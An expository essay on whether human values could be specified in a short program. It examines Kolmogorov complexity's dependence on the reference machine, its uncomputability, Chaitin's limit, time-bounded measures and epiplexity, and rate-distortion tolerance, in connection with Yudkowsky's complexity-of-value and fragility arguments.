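The count would no longer depend on the machine if everyone agreed on one machine, or on a requirement strict enough to exclude machines like M. Bauwens and colleagues examine such a requirement. Kolmogorov asked only that a machine be optimal, meaning that its shortest programs are longer than any other machine's by at most a constant. Solomonoff's machines meet a stricter condition, universality. For any other machine V, adding some fixed string to the front of V's programs must make the universal machine behave exactly like V.

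Requiring universality rules out some optimal machines, such as one that accepts only programs of even length, but it does not rule out any of their complexity functions. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine, there is a universal machine that assigns the same complexity to every string.

The proof uses the fact that some strings can never be the shortest program for anything. A string that starts with a very long run of zeros is never the shortest, because a shorter description can state the number of zeros and then give the rest. A designer can therefore reassign all the strings that start this way to an interpreter for a universal machine. If the run of zeros is long enough, this changes no complexity.

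The one-bit machine M is universal in the stricter sense whenever U is, because putting the bit 1 before U's translation string for any machine gives a translation string for M. Bauwens and colleagues also note that on some universal machines every complexity is even, and on others every complexity is odd. So the question of whether human values take an even number of bits makes sense only for a named machine.

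Other researchers have proposed particular languages. Levin constructed one in 1977 and thought its constants relative to other natural methods would probably stay below a few hundred bits, or below several tens in one version. He added that reducing the arbitrariness to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of "naturalness". Chaitin later built his theory on a version of Lisp, without claiming that it was especially concise. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody else has made essential use of either language.

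John Tromp used combinatory logic, a minimal language whose programs consist only of functions applied to other functions. Its universal program, which can run any other, takes 425 bits. Even in this compact language, his upper bound on the complexity of a pair of objects is the complexity of the first, plus the complexity of the second given the shortest program for the first, plus a constant of 1,876 bits. Theorists normally leave such constants unspecified.

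A language isn't necessarily neutral just because it has a small interpreter for itself. Its designer can add a rule that when a program starts with 0, the machine skips the 0 and runs the rest. That 0 is then a one-bit interpreter for the language, whatever else is built into it.

Translating between a minimal language and a rich one also takes more code in one direction than in the other. A Python program that interprets combinatory logic might take a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits, while an interpreter for all of Python written in combinatory logic would probably be far longer. So if human values don't fit in 16,000 bits of Python, they can't fit in 8,000 bits of combinatory logic. But a proof that they need 16,000 bits of combinatory logic might imply nothing about how many bits they need in Python. Yudkowsky's conjecture about a page of Python code is therefore stronger than the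 same conjecture about a minimal language.

Delahaye and Zenil proposed calling models of computation natural if their outputs converge, and ran experiments comparing two families of very simple models. These were the 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and the 256 simplest one-dimensional cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a fixed rule. They counted how often each family produced each short string, since a string that many programs produce also has a short program. Among strings of three bits, the Turing machines produced 000 and 111 about 44% of the time each, 010 and 101 about 5% each, and the other four less than 2% each. The automata's percentages were different. But when Delahaye and Zenil grouped each string with its mirror image and with the string that swaps its 0s and 1s, the groups had the same order of frequency in both families.

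Soler-Toscano and colleagues extended the method to Turing machines with five states, of which there are more than 26 trillion, and used symmetries to avoid running them all. They obtained estimates for every string of up to 11 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits. They expect exponentially more computing power to bring only a linear increase in length, so a specification of human values, at thousands of bits or more, is far out of reach. The agreement also concerns only the ranking of very short strings. Two families of tiny machines could produce the same ranking and still give quite different lengths to any description of friendship.

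A language can also be natural because it suits human minds. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT²C²*, designed a language to capture the patterns that people notice in strings of 0s and 1s. Its programs can print and repeat, so an alternating string has a short description, but they can't calculate the digits of π. The first 40 binary digits of π should therefore look random in this language, as they do to people, even though a short program in an ordinary programming language can produce them. When people tried to write random strings, the results were simpler in this language than strings from a computer's random number generator, which is some evidence that the language captures something about how people think.

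Such a language would be a poor measure of how complex human values are. It is deliberately less powerful than a universal machine, so the invariance theorem puts no limit on how much longer its descriptions can be than those on U. A language built around human thought would also probably make human concerns look simple, just as a machine with friendship built in does.

### What "reasonable" would have to mean

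Kolmogorov's reply works only if reasonable machines can interpret one another with short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter call this the short compiler assumption, and propose to count a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on a reference machine that everyone accepts. They concede that no such reference machine exists, and that choosing the most natural machine for the role would be circular. They regard this as one of the field's unsolved problems, although they think the choice of machine makes little practical difference as long as it is intuitively natural.

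The circularity is a serious problem for the debate about values. Suppose two machines both output v, a string that encodes human values, on the input 0, but otherwise run different ordinary languages. Each can interpret the other with a short program, because neither interpreter has to spell out v. These machines form a family whose members assign nearly the same length to every string, and all of them assign human values a length of one bit. Python, Lisp and combinatory logic may form another family. Short interpreters can be used to group machines into families, but not to decide which family is reasonable.

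So "reasonable" also has to exclude machines that somebody designed with the answer in mind. The simplest test is to look at a language's history. Python and Lisp pass because they existed before anyone argued about the complexity of value and were designed for other purposes, while M fails. This test doesn't depend on a reference machine, but it isn't mathematical. It also leaves unclear whether to exclude the machine with a thousand everyday definitions, which someone might well build to translate between languages or run a household robot.

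Finally, the word needs a numerical threshold. "Any language with an interpreter of at most 1,000 bits in combinatory logic" describes a definite family. If human values take at least 50,000 bits to specify in combinatory logic, they take at least 49,000 bits in every language of that family. Python almost certainly would not belong to it.

Naming the machine is simpler. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff observe that anyone who regards one model of computation as canonical can use its complexity measure and ignore the constant. Yudkowsky's conjecture does this, at least if it also fixes the version of Python and the available libraries. Anyone could then refute it by producing the page.

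## Why the shortest description cannot be computed

Yudkowsky's conjecture is harder to confirm than to refute, because confirming it means showing that no page of Python specifies human values. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that no general method can find the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.

### A definite number that no general method finds

Suppose that people have agreed on a reference machine and on a string v that represents human values. At least one program prints v, because a program can contain v and copy it out. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the programs that print v have a smallest length. K(v) is precisely defined as that length.

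K does not change when someone discovers a shorter program, but some people still conclude that it is not a proper quantity because it is so hard to find. A reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog called the concept "ill-posed" and gave Feigenbaum's constants as an example. A short program can calculate these two numbers from the study of chaos, but nobody knew that until Feigenbaum's work. The reader asked whether their complexity had dropped at that moment. Aaronson replied in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2011) that it had not, just as a large number does not become composite when someone first writes it down. If a short program for human values exists, K(v) is already small, and finding the program would change only what people know.

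Aaronson distinguishes "well-defined" from "computable". A function is computable if a single program returns the right answer for every input. Whether a program eventually halts is a well-defined question, but no algorithm answers it for every program. He also borrows the example of a function that returns 1 if God exists and 0 if not. He calls it ill-defined, but it is computable because it always returns the same number, and a trivial program can print 1 or 0.

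For any single string, some program outputs the value of K. If K(v) is 812,455, the program "print 812,455" does so. No program can compute K for every string, but that does not by itself make K(v) unknowable. The difficulty with v is showing which number is correct.

### The proof

Running every program in order of length until one prints x is not a reliable way to find K(x), because some programs run forever and no general method can distinguish them from programs that only need more time. If a 500-bit program has printed x and a 300-bit program is still running, K(x) might be 500 or 300.

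Bédard gives a short proof that no program can compute the complexity K(x) of every string x. Suppose a program M could. A second program could then go through all strings in order, use M to find the complexity of each, and print the first string z whose complexity is greater than some number B. Such a string must exist because only finitely many programs have B bits or fewer.

Let B be a million, and suppose that M and the other instructions take 10,000 bits. Writing B in a form that marks where the number ends takes about 41 more. The second program is then about 10,041 bits long and prints z, so K(z) is at most about 10,041. But the program prints z only because K(z) is greater than a million, which is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. The same contradiction arises however long M is, because B can be far larger than the number of bits needed to write it. If M took a billion bits, B could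 be a trillion.

The proof is a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". That phrase describes the number in nineteen syllables, which is a contradiction. In English, the paradox depends on what "described" means. In the proof, a description is a program that prints the string, so the contradiction shows that M does not exist.

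The same search also rules out a method that is never wrong by more than 30,000 bits, which might have been good enough given that the choice of machine already makes K uncertain by a constant. The second program can search until it finds an estimate above B + 30,000, which guarantees a complexity above B. Bauwens and colleagues point out that no computable function stays within a constant of K, whichever optimal machine one chooses.

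### Bounds from above and from below

Any program that prints x and halts puts an upper limit on K(x). A compressed file with its decompression program attached is one example. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, also describes a way to improve such limits. The method runs every program for n steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As n grows, the record never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x) and stays there. But the procedure doesn't show when this has happened, because the record might stand at 500 bits for a century before a slow 300-bit program finishes.

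Researchers can therefore measure upper bounds in practice, and some have done so for tasks that language models perform. No comparable procedure exists for lower bounds. A computable lower bound is a method that, for some or all strings x, returns a number no greater than K(x). Always returning 0 is one such method. Shen proves that each such method has a constant that its answers never exceed, however long and irregular the strings are. If its answers grew without limit, the method could replace M in the search for z.

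Failure to compress a string is weak evidence that its complexity is high. A pseudorandom generator, a kind of program used in cryptography, might stretch a seed of 1,000 bits into ten billion. If certain widely believed but unproven assumptions hold, no reasonably fast test can distinguish the output from coin tosses. An ordinary compression program would leave the output at about ten billion bits, even though the output's complexity is at most the combined length of the seed and the generator.

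### Chaitin's limit

In the early 1970s, Chaitin showed that the lower bounds that can be proved for individual strings have a fairly low limit. His theorem applies to formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a program can list every provable statement. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics. If everything a system proves is true, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any string x.

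The proof uses another search, in which a program lists the system's proofs until it finds one that concludes "K(y) > L" for some string y, and then prints y. The program contains the axioms, the rules, the number L and a few instructions. If it is at most L bits long, it has printed a string that supposedly needs more than L bits, which is a contradiction. So no such proof exists for any L at least as large as the program's length in bits.

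To illustrate, Bédard supposes that ZFC takes 5,000 bits to describe. Most strings of 6,000 bits have a complexity above 5,000, but ZFC cannot prove this for any of them. Shen roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of system and machine. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove this.

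By Shen's estimate, nobody could prove from the usual axioms that human values need at least a million bits, even if it were true and they had v in front of them. To prove that values need at most a million bits, someone would only have to produce a program of that length that prints v. Checking that v really represents human values is a separate problem. Yudkowsky's illustrative figure of 8,000 bits may be below the limit of what can be proved, so a proof that values need at least that many bits might exist. But it would have to show that none of the nearly 2^8000 shorter programs prints v.

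Stronger axioms can raise the limit. Someone could add the statement "K(v) > 1,000,000" as an axiom, and the new system would prove it in one line, but the axiom would have to contain v. More generally, the search program consists mostly of the system's own description, so a system that can prove that some string needs a million bits must itself take roughly a million bits or more to describe.

However, long axioms do not guarantee a high limit. Chaitin's theorem is usually interpreted to mean that a system's complexity determines its limit and is a good measure of its strength. Raatikainen rejects this interpretation in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998) and offers counterexamples. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), his main argument is that the limit depends strongly on the choice of reference machine. So the limit L, like K(v), is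 a definite number only once a reference machine is chosen.

*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that an algorithm can compute a valid limit for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, given the system's description. But no algorithm can then name, for every such system, a string whose complexity is above the limit, although all but finitely many strings qualify. A person can produce such a string with near certainty by flipping a coin enough times. The confidence comes from knowing how the string was produced, since there is no proof about the string itself.

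### The counting argument

Defenders of the complexity-of-value thesis also rely on the string analogy in Arbital's entry, which states that fewer than one in 1,024 of all 1,000-byte strings compress to 990 bytes.

That figure is far too cautious. A thousand bytes are 8,000 bits, and 990 bytes are 7,920 bits. There are 2^7921 − 1 programs of at most 7,920 bits, and each prints at most one string. The share of 8,000-bit strings that compress this far is therefore at most

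$$\frac{2^{7921}-1}{2^{8000}}\ <\ 2^{-79},$$

or fewer than one in 6 × 10^23. "Fewer than one in 1,024" is the bound for strings that compress by more than ten bits, so the entry may have mixed up bits and bytes. For compression to 10 bytes, which the entry also mentions, the share is below 2^−7919.

The corrected figure makes the argument stronger if human values resemble a string drawn uniformly at random. But the count gives no reason to think they do, because it limits how many strings can be simple without identifying which ones are. It holds on every machine, including M, where nearly all 8,000-bit strings are incompressible but v takes one bit.

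Most strings that people write are not like random ones. In the usual encoding of plain English text, every byte starts with a 0. A program can leave out those zeros and restore them when it prints, which saves 1,000 bits on a 1,000-character text, minus the length of a short instruction. Every 1,000-character page of English in this encoding has the pattern, but only one in 2^1000 of all 8,000-bit strings does. Using the counting argument to predict that a page of English will not compress by ten bytes would therefore almost always give the wrong answer.

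Human values come from genes, brains and experience, which are all highly structured. A uniform draw is therefore a poor model of their origin, but they are not necessarily simple, since experience can add many bits. With coin tosses, the source is known, so 2^−79 is a real probability. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for values, so 2^−79 is not the probability that they compress by ten bytes.

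A different distribution can reverse the expectation. Bédard describes one of Solomonoff's ideas as replacing a monkey at a typewriter with a monkey at a computer, whose random keystrokes form a program instead of a text. If each key is 0 or 1, the monkey at the typewriter produces a million zeros with probability 2^−1,000,000. If some 100-bit program prints a million zeros, the monkey at the computer produces them with probability at least 2^−100. Simple outputs are then much more likely than typical strings of the same length. It isn't obvious that either random process is a good model of how people came to have their values.

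If the 1,000 bytes in Yudkowsky's example are the shortest specification of worthwhile happiness, they are incompressible by definition and the counting argument adds nothing. If they are just one specification that someone wrote, a much shorter one might exist.

### What failed reductions show

Arbital's entry says that so many simple principles have been proposed that there is "no central demonstration" that every one must fail. If the length in question is above Chaitin's limit for a formal system, no such demonstration is possible in that system. The remaining evidence is the record of attempts to find a simple principle, such as Bentham's and Schmidhuber's.

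Each failed attempt to specify human values rules out one candidate. There are about 2^1000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, and philosophers have tried a tiny fraction of them. They tried the ideas they found most promising, so these failures are stronger evidence than the failure of the same number of arbitrary programs. But most of those ideas are principles that fit in a sentence of ordinary language. Their failure is good evidence that no familiar one-sentence principle captures human values, but little evidence about whether a specification takes 5,000 bits or 5 million.

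Long series of failures have also ended in success. Ptolemy's account of the planets needed many separate corrections, and later astronomers found that a few laws of mechanics predict the same positions at least as accurately. Before those laws were known, the record would have suggested that planetary motion was complicated. A defender of the thesis could answer that ethics has gone differently, since in Yudkowsky's dialogue about worthwhile happiness every correction makes the specification longer and no later idea makes the earlier corrections unnecessary. This is a fair reason to expect that values are complex, but it doesn't establish how many bits are needed to specify them.

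### What an uncomputable definition can do

Aaronson argues that K is useful even though it cannot be computed. He thinks the definition gives a clear meaning to the loose idea that a string has no patterns, and turns hundreds of intuitions into provable statements, such as that the overwhelming majority of strings are patternless. He compares K with continuity. No measurement can establish that a physical curve is continuous, because that would take infinite precision, but physicists still use calculus.

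Upper bounds also have practical uses. Researchers can compare two DNA sequences without knowing the true complexity of either. They can compress each one with gzip, an ordinary compression program, and then compress the two together. If the sequences are similar, the joint file is much smaller than the two separate files combined.

Much of this defence carries over to human values. Once people have fixed the string and the machine, "K(v) is at least a million" is either true or false, even if nobody can prove it. General inequalities also hold without anyone calculating K. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, for example, compares the complexity of a person's policy with that of the absurd explanations of it, without calculating either. The gzip method carries over less easily, because researchers have DNA sequences to compress but nobody has v.

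Aaronson accepts that the dependence on a programming language is a legitimate criticism, but says the translation constants are usually not unreasonably large. He judges their size against a mole, about 6 × 10^23, which is a natural unit for discussions of entropy. His post grew out of a discussion of how cream mixes into coffee, where a constant of 30,000 bits is negligible, but it is not negligible for a specification of 8,000 bits.

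The defence does not justify treating a particular large N as established. The argument from a shortage of training information needs a lower bound, that specifying human values takes at least N bits. If N is a Kolmogorov complexity, people can conjecture this bound or assign it a probability, but they cannot prove it when N is above Chaitin's limit. Exhibiting a specification would establish an upper bound, which would help the argument's critics, since training can more easily supply a smaller number of bits. Marklund and colleagues could prove a lower bound of millions of bits because they measured mutual information, under assumed probabilities for the designer's preferences, rather than the length of a shortest program.

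## Short descriptions that take too long to run

K counts only a program's length, so two programs of the same length count equally even if one finishes in a microsecond and the other in a trillion years. A short program could therefore specify human values but take too long to run to be useful. Arbital's entry contains an example, the 100-state machine that re-runs evolution.

The machine creates a hundred billion intelligent species, discards nearly all of them, and picks out one that resembles humanity. Yudkowsky rules it out because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would commit "mindcrime", which means wronging minds that exist inside a computation.

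The first ground amounts to a limit on computing, but the limit is unspecified and would shift as computers improve. The second is a moral judgment, so people would have to use some of their values to decide which descriptions of their values count.

### Finding humans in the output

A simulation of history contains human values only in the sense that a library contains the answer to a question. The program also has to find the right species and read its values. If s is the code for the simulation, a is the address of the humans in it, and d is the code that extracts values from the people at that address, then

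$$K(v)\ \le\ |s|+|a|+|d|+c.$$

The address can be short. Picking one species out of a hundred billion takes 37 bits. The visible universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so an address in a simulation of all of it, accurate to a cubic metre and a second, takes about 330 bits.

Both figures assume that the simulation produces humans without further input. If chance events shaped human history, a short program can reproduce that history only by running all the alternatives, and the address must also specify which one to look at. A history that depended on a million coin tosses would need up to a million extra bits. The address could be much shorter if many alternatives contain people with nearly the same values, and the example of a hundred billion species assumes something like this. Nobody knows how often evolution produces anything close to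 humanity.

The length of d is also unknown, because behaviour alone does not determine values and nobody has a rule for reading them from a brain. Yudkowsky only supposes that a machine with 100 states could do all three jobs.

A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post about learning human values, thinks "just a few bits" would be enough with infinite computing power, because very simple physical laws ultimately generated both the brain's reward function and the experience that trained it. This accounts for s, but the address and the extraction code must still be specified.

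### Chess from its rules

Chess is an easier case, because the rules settle what perfect play is and nobody has to find it inside a simulated world. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes, or a few thousand bits, according to Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. A short procedure called minimax does the rest:

1. Label every position where the game is over as a win, loss or draw for the player whose turn it is.
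2. Work backwards. A position is a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and otherwise a draw.
3. When every position has a label, always choose a move that leaves the opponent with the worst one.

Shannon estimated in 1950 that a full search of chess from the opening position would have to examine about 10^120 lines of play. A computer that examined 10^18 lines per second would need about 10^102 seconds.

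DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays better than any human and chooses its moves quickly. Its neural network has tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, 20 million parameters would take 320 million bits.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its training algorithm is also short, so "run this algorithm on these rules" is a third description. Running it produces the network, but takes thousands of hours of computation on Google's specialized chips.

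| Description | Length | Computing before play | Computing per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and minimax | A few thousand bits | None | About 10^120 lines of play for the first move |
| Rules and training algorithm | Short | Thousands of chip-hours | Small |
| Trained network | Hundreds of millions of bits | None | Small |

These descriptions don't specify exactly the same player, since minimax plays perfectly and AlphaZero only very well. The size of the network is also only an upper limit on the bits a fast, strong player needs, because networks usually compress well and other chess programs store less and examine more positions per move. But nobody has a program of a few thousand bits that plays as well as AlphaZero without either a long search or a long period of training.

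### Charging for time

There are two standard ways to make running time count. Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Levin's measure, Kt(x), has no cut-off and adds a charge for time instead:

$$Kt(x)=\min_q\ \big\{\,|q|+\log_2(\text{steps that } q \text{ takes to output } x)\,\big\}.$$

The logarithm comes from searching for programs. Suppose a search runs all programs in parallel and gives each one half as much time as a program one bit shorter. Adding one bit to a program's length then doubles the wait for its output, and so does doubling its running time. The search produces x after roughly 2^Kt(x) steps.

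This penalty for time is sensible in a blind search, but very small for anybody who wants to use the result. A chess program answers questions instead of printing one string, so the penalty can apply to the steps it takes per move. If the rules and minimax take 4,000 bits, 10^120 steps add only 399 bits, for a total of 4,399. The network takes 320 million bits, plus about 40 if it needs a trillion steps per move. Levin's measure therefore favours minimax by a factor of more than 70,000, even though minimax would never finish computing its first move.

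The same happens with the machine that re-runs evolution. Even if it took 10^1000 steps, its total would rise only from 1,700 bits to about 5,000, still below Yudkowsky's illustrative figure of 8,000 bits for worthwhile happiness.

A hard limit of t steps excludes these programs. It also makes K^t computable, unlike K, because any program still running after t steps can be ignored. Running every program for t steps would in principle give K^t(v) exactly, whereas it gives only an upper bound on K(v). If K^t(v) is greater than a million, a proof exists, although it might consist of checking about 2^1,000,000 programs one at a time.

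A drawback of limiting the running time to t is that the number of bits then depends on t. It falls towards K(v), the number with no limit, as t grows. A limit can therefore only raise the number of bits needed to specify values, which helps anyone who argues that the number is large, as long as they say which limit they mean.

The choice of reference machine matters here too. Running a program through an interpreter makes it slower as well as longer, so a description that stays within a limit of 10^20 steps on one machine may exceed it on another. The invariance theorem still holds, but only if the second machine is allowed more time.

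### What a bounded observer can learn

AlphaZero raises a puzzle about where the information in its network came from. In Shannon's theory, processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. Kolmogorov complexity hardly grows under computation either, as in the Game of Life example.

On both accounts, AlphaZero's thousands of hours of self-play added almost no information to the rules of chess. Yet AlphaZero plainly learned a lot, and developers improve language models by training them on text that other models generated. Finzi and colleagues attribute the conflict to both theories' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

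Limiting running time does not solve the problem, because K^t limits only how long a program takes to run, not how long it takes to find. A pseudorandom generator runs quickly, so K^t of its output is small even for a modest t, but an observer without the seed has no feasible way to find that short program.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It applies to a random source of data X and a limit T on computing. The candidates are programs P that can both generate samples and calculate probabilities within the limit. Each has a total cost, which is its own length plus the average number of bits it takes to encode the data using its probabilities:

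$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big].$$

The length of the program that minimizes the sum is the epiplexity of the source, the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to that observer. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has time-bounded entropy of nearly its full length and epiplexity barely more than a constant.

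Since nobody can search through all programs, researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method plots a network's prediction error during training. The area between the curve and its final level is roughly the number of bits the network absorbed. A more rigorous method, which encodes the training run itself, usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

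Finzi and colleagues tested three of the 256 simplest cellular automata, each of which can be named in eight bits. They ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained models to predict the last row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30, and epiplexity was low for both. On rule 54 the models kept improving with more computing, and epiplexity was high. The three generating programs have practically the same length, so Kolmogorov complexity could hardly distinguish the rules.

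More computing can also lower the figure. When models predicted the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, they extracted more structure as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, models that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned to apply the short rule step by step. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data. A simulation of physics might be a much shorter description, but they think it would probably need more computing than any physical observer could have.

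In other tests, chess records that gave the final board before the moves had higher epiplexity than similar records that gave the moves first. A model trained on the board-first records was later better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. Web text had more epiplexity than chess records, which had more than small images. The images contained the most information overall, but over 99% of it was random detail such as exact pixel values.

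Epiplexity is the amount of structure in the data, whether or not it is relevant to a later task. The proofs also guarantee much less epiplexity than the estimates suggest. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove only that, for some sources, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data.

### Choosing a limit for human values

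Under any limit on running time that people could meet, nobody can recompute the history that produced Maria's values, so whatever her experience contributed must already be in the program, as data or in some compressed form. This is a better reason to expect a large number of bits than the analogy with random strings, because it is based on how values came about. But we can't tell from it how large the number is, since most of what happened to Maria probably left no trace in her values.

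Somebody would still have to decide what the limit covers. In the chess example, a limit on computing per move allows the short training algorithm, because all of its heavy computing happens before the game, but a limit on total computing might not. Finzi and colleagues count the computing used both to train a model and to run it, whereas V-entropy, a similar earlier measure, limits only the computing used to run it. A developer with enough computing power for one enormous calculation might work out a specification of values, store it, and consult it afterward with little further computing.

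A limit on running time could also exclude descriptions that are useful even though nobody can run them. For example, a chess player can prove a fact about perfect play, such as that a position is a forced mate in two, without searching 10^120 lines. Christiano hoped that an AI could reason in this way about a utility function that it could not compute.

Epiplexity measures a source of data, and human values are not one, so a researcher would have to choose data to represent them, such as a large collection of people's judgments about particular cases. The result would include every regularity that helps to predict those judgments, including prejudices and common mistakes. It would also depend on the size of the collection. For text, the formula that Finzi and colleagues derive for very large computing budgets implies that ten times as much data has about five times the epiplexity, and that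 a trillion tokens have roughly 90 billion bits.

Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse when the learner receives the simulator's code.

The exact time limit matters if K^t(v) changes substantially across feasible budgets, as it does for AlphaZero's network. Suppose that training took 3,000 chip-hours at 10^14 steps per second, or about 10^21 steps. With a smaller budget, the shortest known description is the network itself, compressed as far as possible, but with a larger one it is the training algorithm and the rules of the game. K^t(v) would drop similarly for human values only if a short procedure could generate them in a feasible number of steps, and nobody has found one.

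## How close a match must be

Someone who just wants a strong chess opponent can accept either minimax or AlphaZero, and a programmer may then describe whichever takes fewer bits. The same applies to human values once people have set a tolerance, because any goal in the acceptable set will do. If v is the target, δ the tolerance and d a measure of the distance between goals, the number of bits needed is

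$$N(\delta)=\min\{K(g): d(v,g)\le\delta\}.$$

A larger tolerance admits more goals, so N(δ) falls or stays level as δ grows. The number of bits needed to specify human values therefore depends on the tolerance chosen. Researchers have measured this relationship for tasks that language models perform, but not for human values.

### A thousand yes-or-no judgements

Suppose Maria's values consist of her answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a friend may read her letters. The answers are independent, and someone who hasn't heard them considers yes and no equally likely. Sending all the answers without error takes 1,000 bits.

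Now suppose that 100 wrong answers would be acceptable. The sender could save 200 bits by transmitting 800 answers and letting the receiver guess the other 200. About half the guesses would be wrong, giving about 100 errors.

In a better method, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a list of complete answer sheets, chosen so that every possible sheet differs by at most 100 answers from one on the list. The sender then transmits the number of a listed sheet that is within 100 answers of Maria's. There are 2^1000 possible sheets, and each has about 2^465 sheets within 100 answers of it, so the list needs at least about 2^535 entries. Sending a number from a list of that length takes about 535 bits, far fewer than 800.

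For n questions and a permitted share δ of wrong answers, up to one half, the number of bits approaches

$$n\,\big(1-H(\delta)\big),\qquad H(\delta)=\delta\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}+(1-\delta)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

H(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. For 1,000 questions and 10% errors, the formula gives 531 bits. The difference from 535 matters less as the number of questions grows.

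| Wrong answers allowed | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 1% | 919 |
| 5% | 714 |
| 10% | 531 |
| 20% | 278 |
| 50% | 0 |

Allowing the first few errors saves the most bits. Allowing ten wrong answers saves 81 bits, or about eight per error, while going from 200 wrong answers to 500 saves less than one per error. At 50% accuracy the receiver needs no message, because guessing does as well.

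The formula is one case of a theorem of Shannon's that Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, present in its general form. Let X be the message that the source emits, Y the version that the receiver ends up with, and d any measure of how bad it is to receive Y in place of X. If the average badness may be at most D, then the fewest bits per message are

$$R(D)=\min_{Y:\ \mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)]\,\le\,D} I(X;Y).$$

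Shannon noted in 1948 that exact transmission of a source that varies continuously would take infinitely many bits, but that in practice people are interested "only in transmission to within a given tolerance". The number of bits needed to specify human values may also be finite only if some tolerance is allowed. A scoring function has to weigh friendship against safety, and if the weight can be any real number, an exact specification will usually be infinitely long.

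The number also depends on which errors matter. Suppose that Maria cares about only ten of the 1,000 questions. If the receiver knows which ten they are, ten bits are enough. If not, the sender could identify them with 78 more bits, but 16 bits in total are enough. The sender and receiver can agree in advance on a list of 65,536 answer sheets that includes, for any ten questions and any answers to them, a sheet with those answers. (At least 95% of random lists of that length have this property.) The sender then transmits the number of a sheet that matches Maria's ten answers, and the receiver gets them right without learning which questions mattered. The number of bits falls from 1,000 to 16 even though Maria's answers are the same.

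In a mixed case, ten answers have to be right and the other 990 may contain 10% errors. Specifying the answers this closely takes about 536 bits, only five more than allowing 10% errors everywhere. But if errors are equally likely to fall on any question, the 531-bit message gets all ten of those answers right only about 35% of the time. A tolerance that ignores which answers matter most can therefore give a much worse result for almost the same number of bits.

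### One set of answers instead of an average

Shannon's formula averages over all the answers that Maria might have given. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity* defines a curve for one particular string. For each distance δ, the curve gives the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string within δ of the original. This length is N(δ) for strings.

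If no program for the string is shorter than the string itself, its curve is nearly the same as Shannon's. Other strings can have curves of many shapes. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that nearly any curve that never rises, and never falls faster than a patternless string's, is approximately the curve of some string. One of their examples, scaled to a million bits, takes about 732,000 bits to describe exactly. A copy with a sixth of its bits wrong takes only about 82,000, and so does a copy with a third wrong.

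They also describe an experiment with a simple picture of a cross, to which the experimenters had added random noise. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits with an ordinary compression program. The best approximation at about 250 bits matched the original cross except for three pixels, and further bits went into reproducing the noise. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi used standard compressors in the same way on several kinds of objects, because the exact curves are as uncomputable as K.

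If a record of people's moral judgements resembled the noisy cross, a short principle would account for most of it, and the rest would be accidents that nobody needs to preserve. Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure in effect assumes this structure. Researchers could look for it in a large collection of judgements, but compression alone can't separate accidents from things people care about. Maria's readiness to drive through the night for two particular people looks like noise in a general theory of friendship, yet it may be what she would least like to lose.

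### Damaged text and worse recommendations

Yudkowsky's fragility claim is that a nearly right specification, with 950 of 1,000 bytes correct, might yield no value. Arbital gives the example of an AI that understands everything about a life well lived except that somebody has to be conscious to live it.

Yudkowsky made this case earlier and more fully in the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). It describes a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, so it spends the rest of time replaying a single, highly optimized experience. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. He grants that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but he thinks more than one kind of omission would.

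He would accept a wide range of outcomes and would be glad of a galactic civilization full of strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine. But he thinks very few goals lead to such a future, and nearly all the others lead to something dull and pointless.

The phrase "950 bytes of the full definition" could mean the original text with 50 bytes missing or wrong, or the best definition that anyone could write in 950 bytes.

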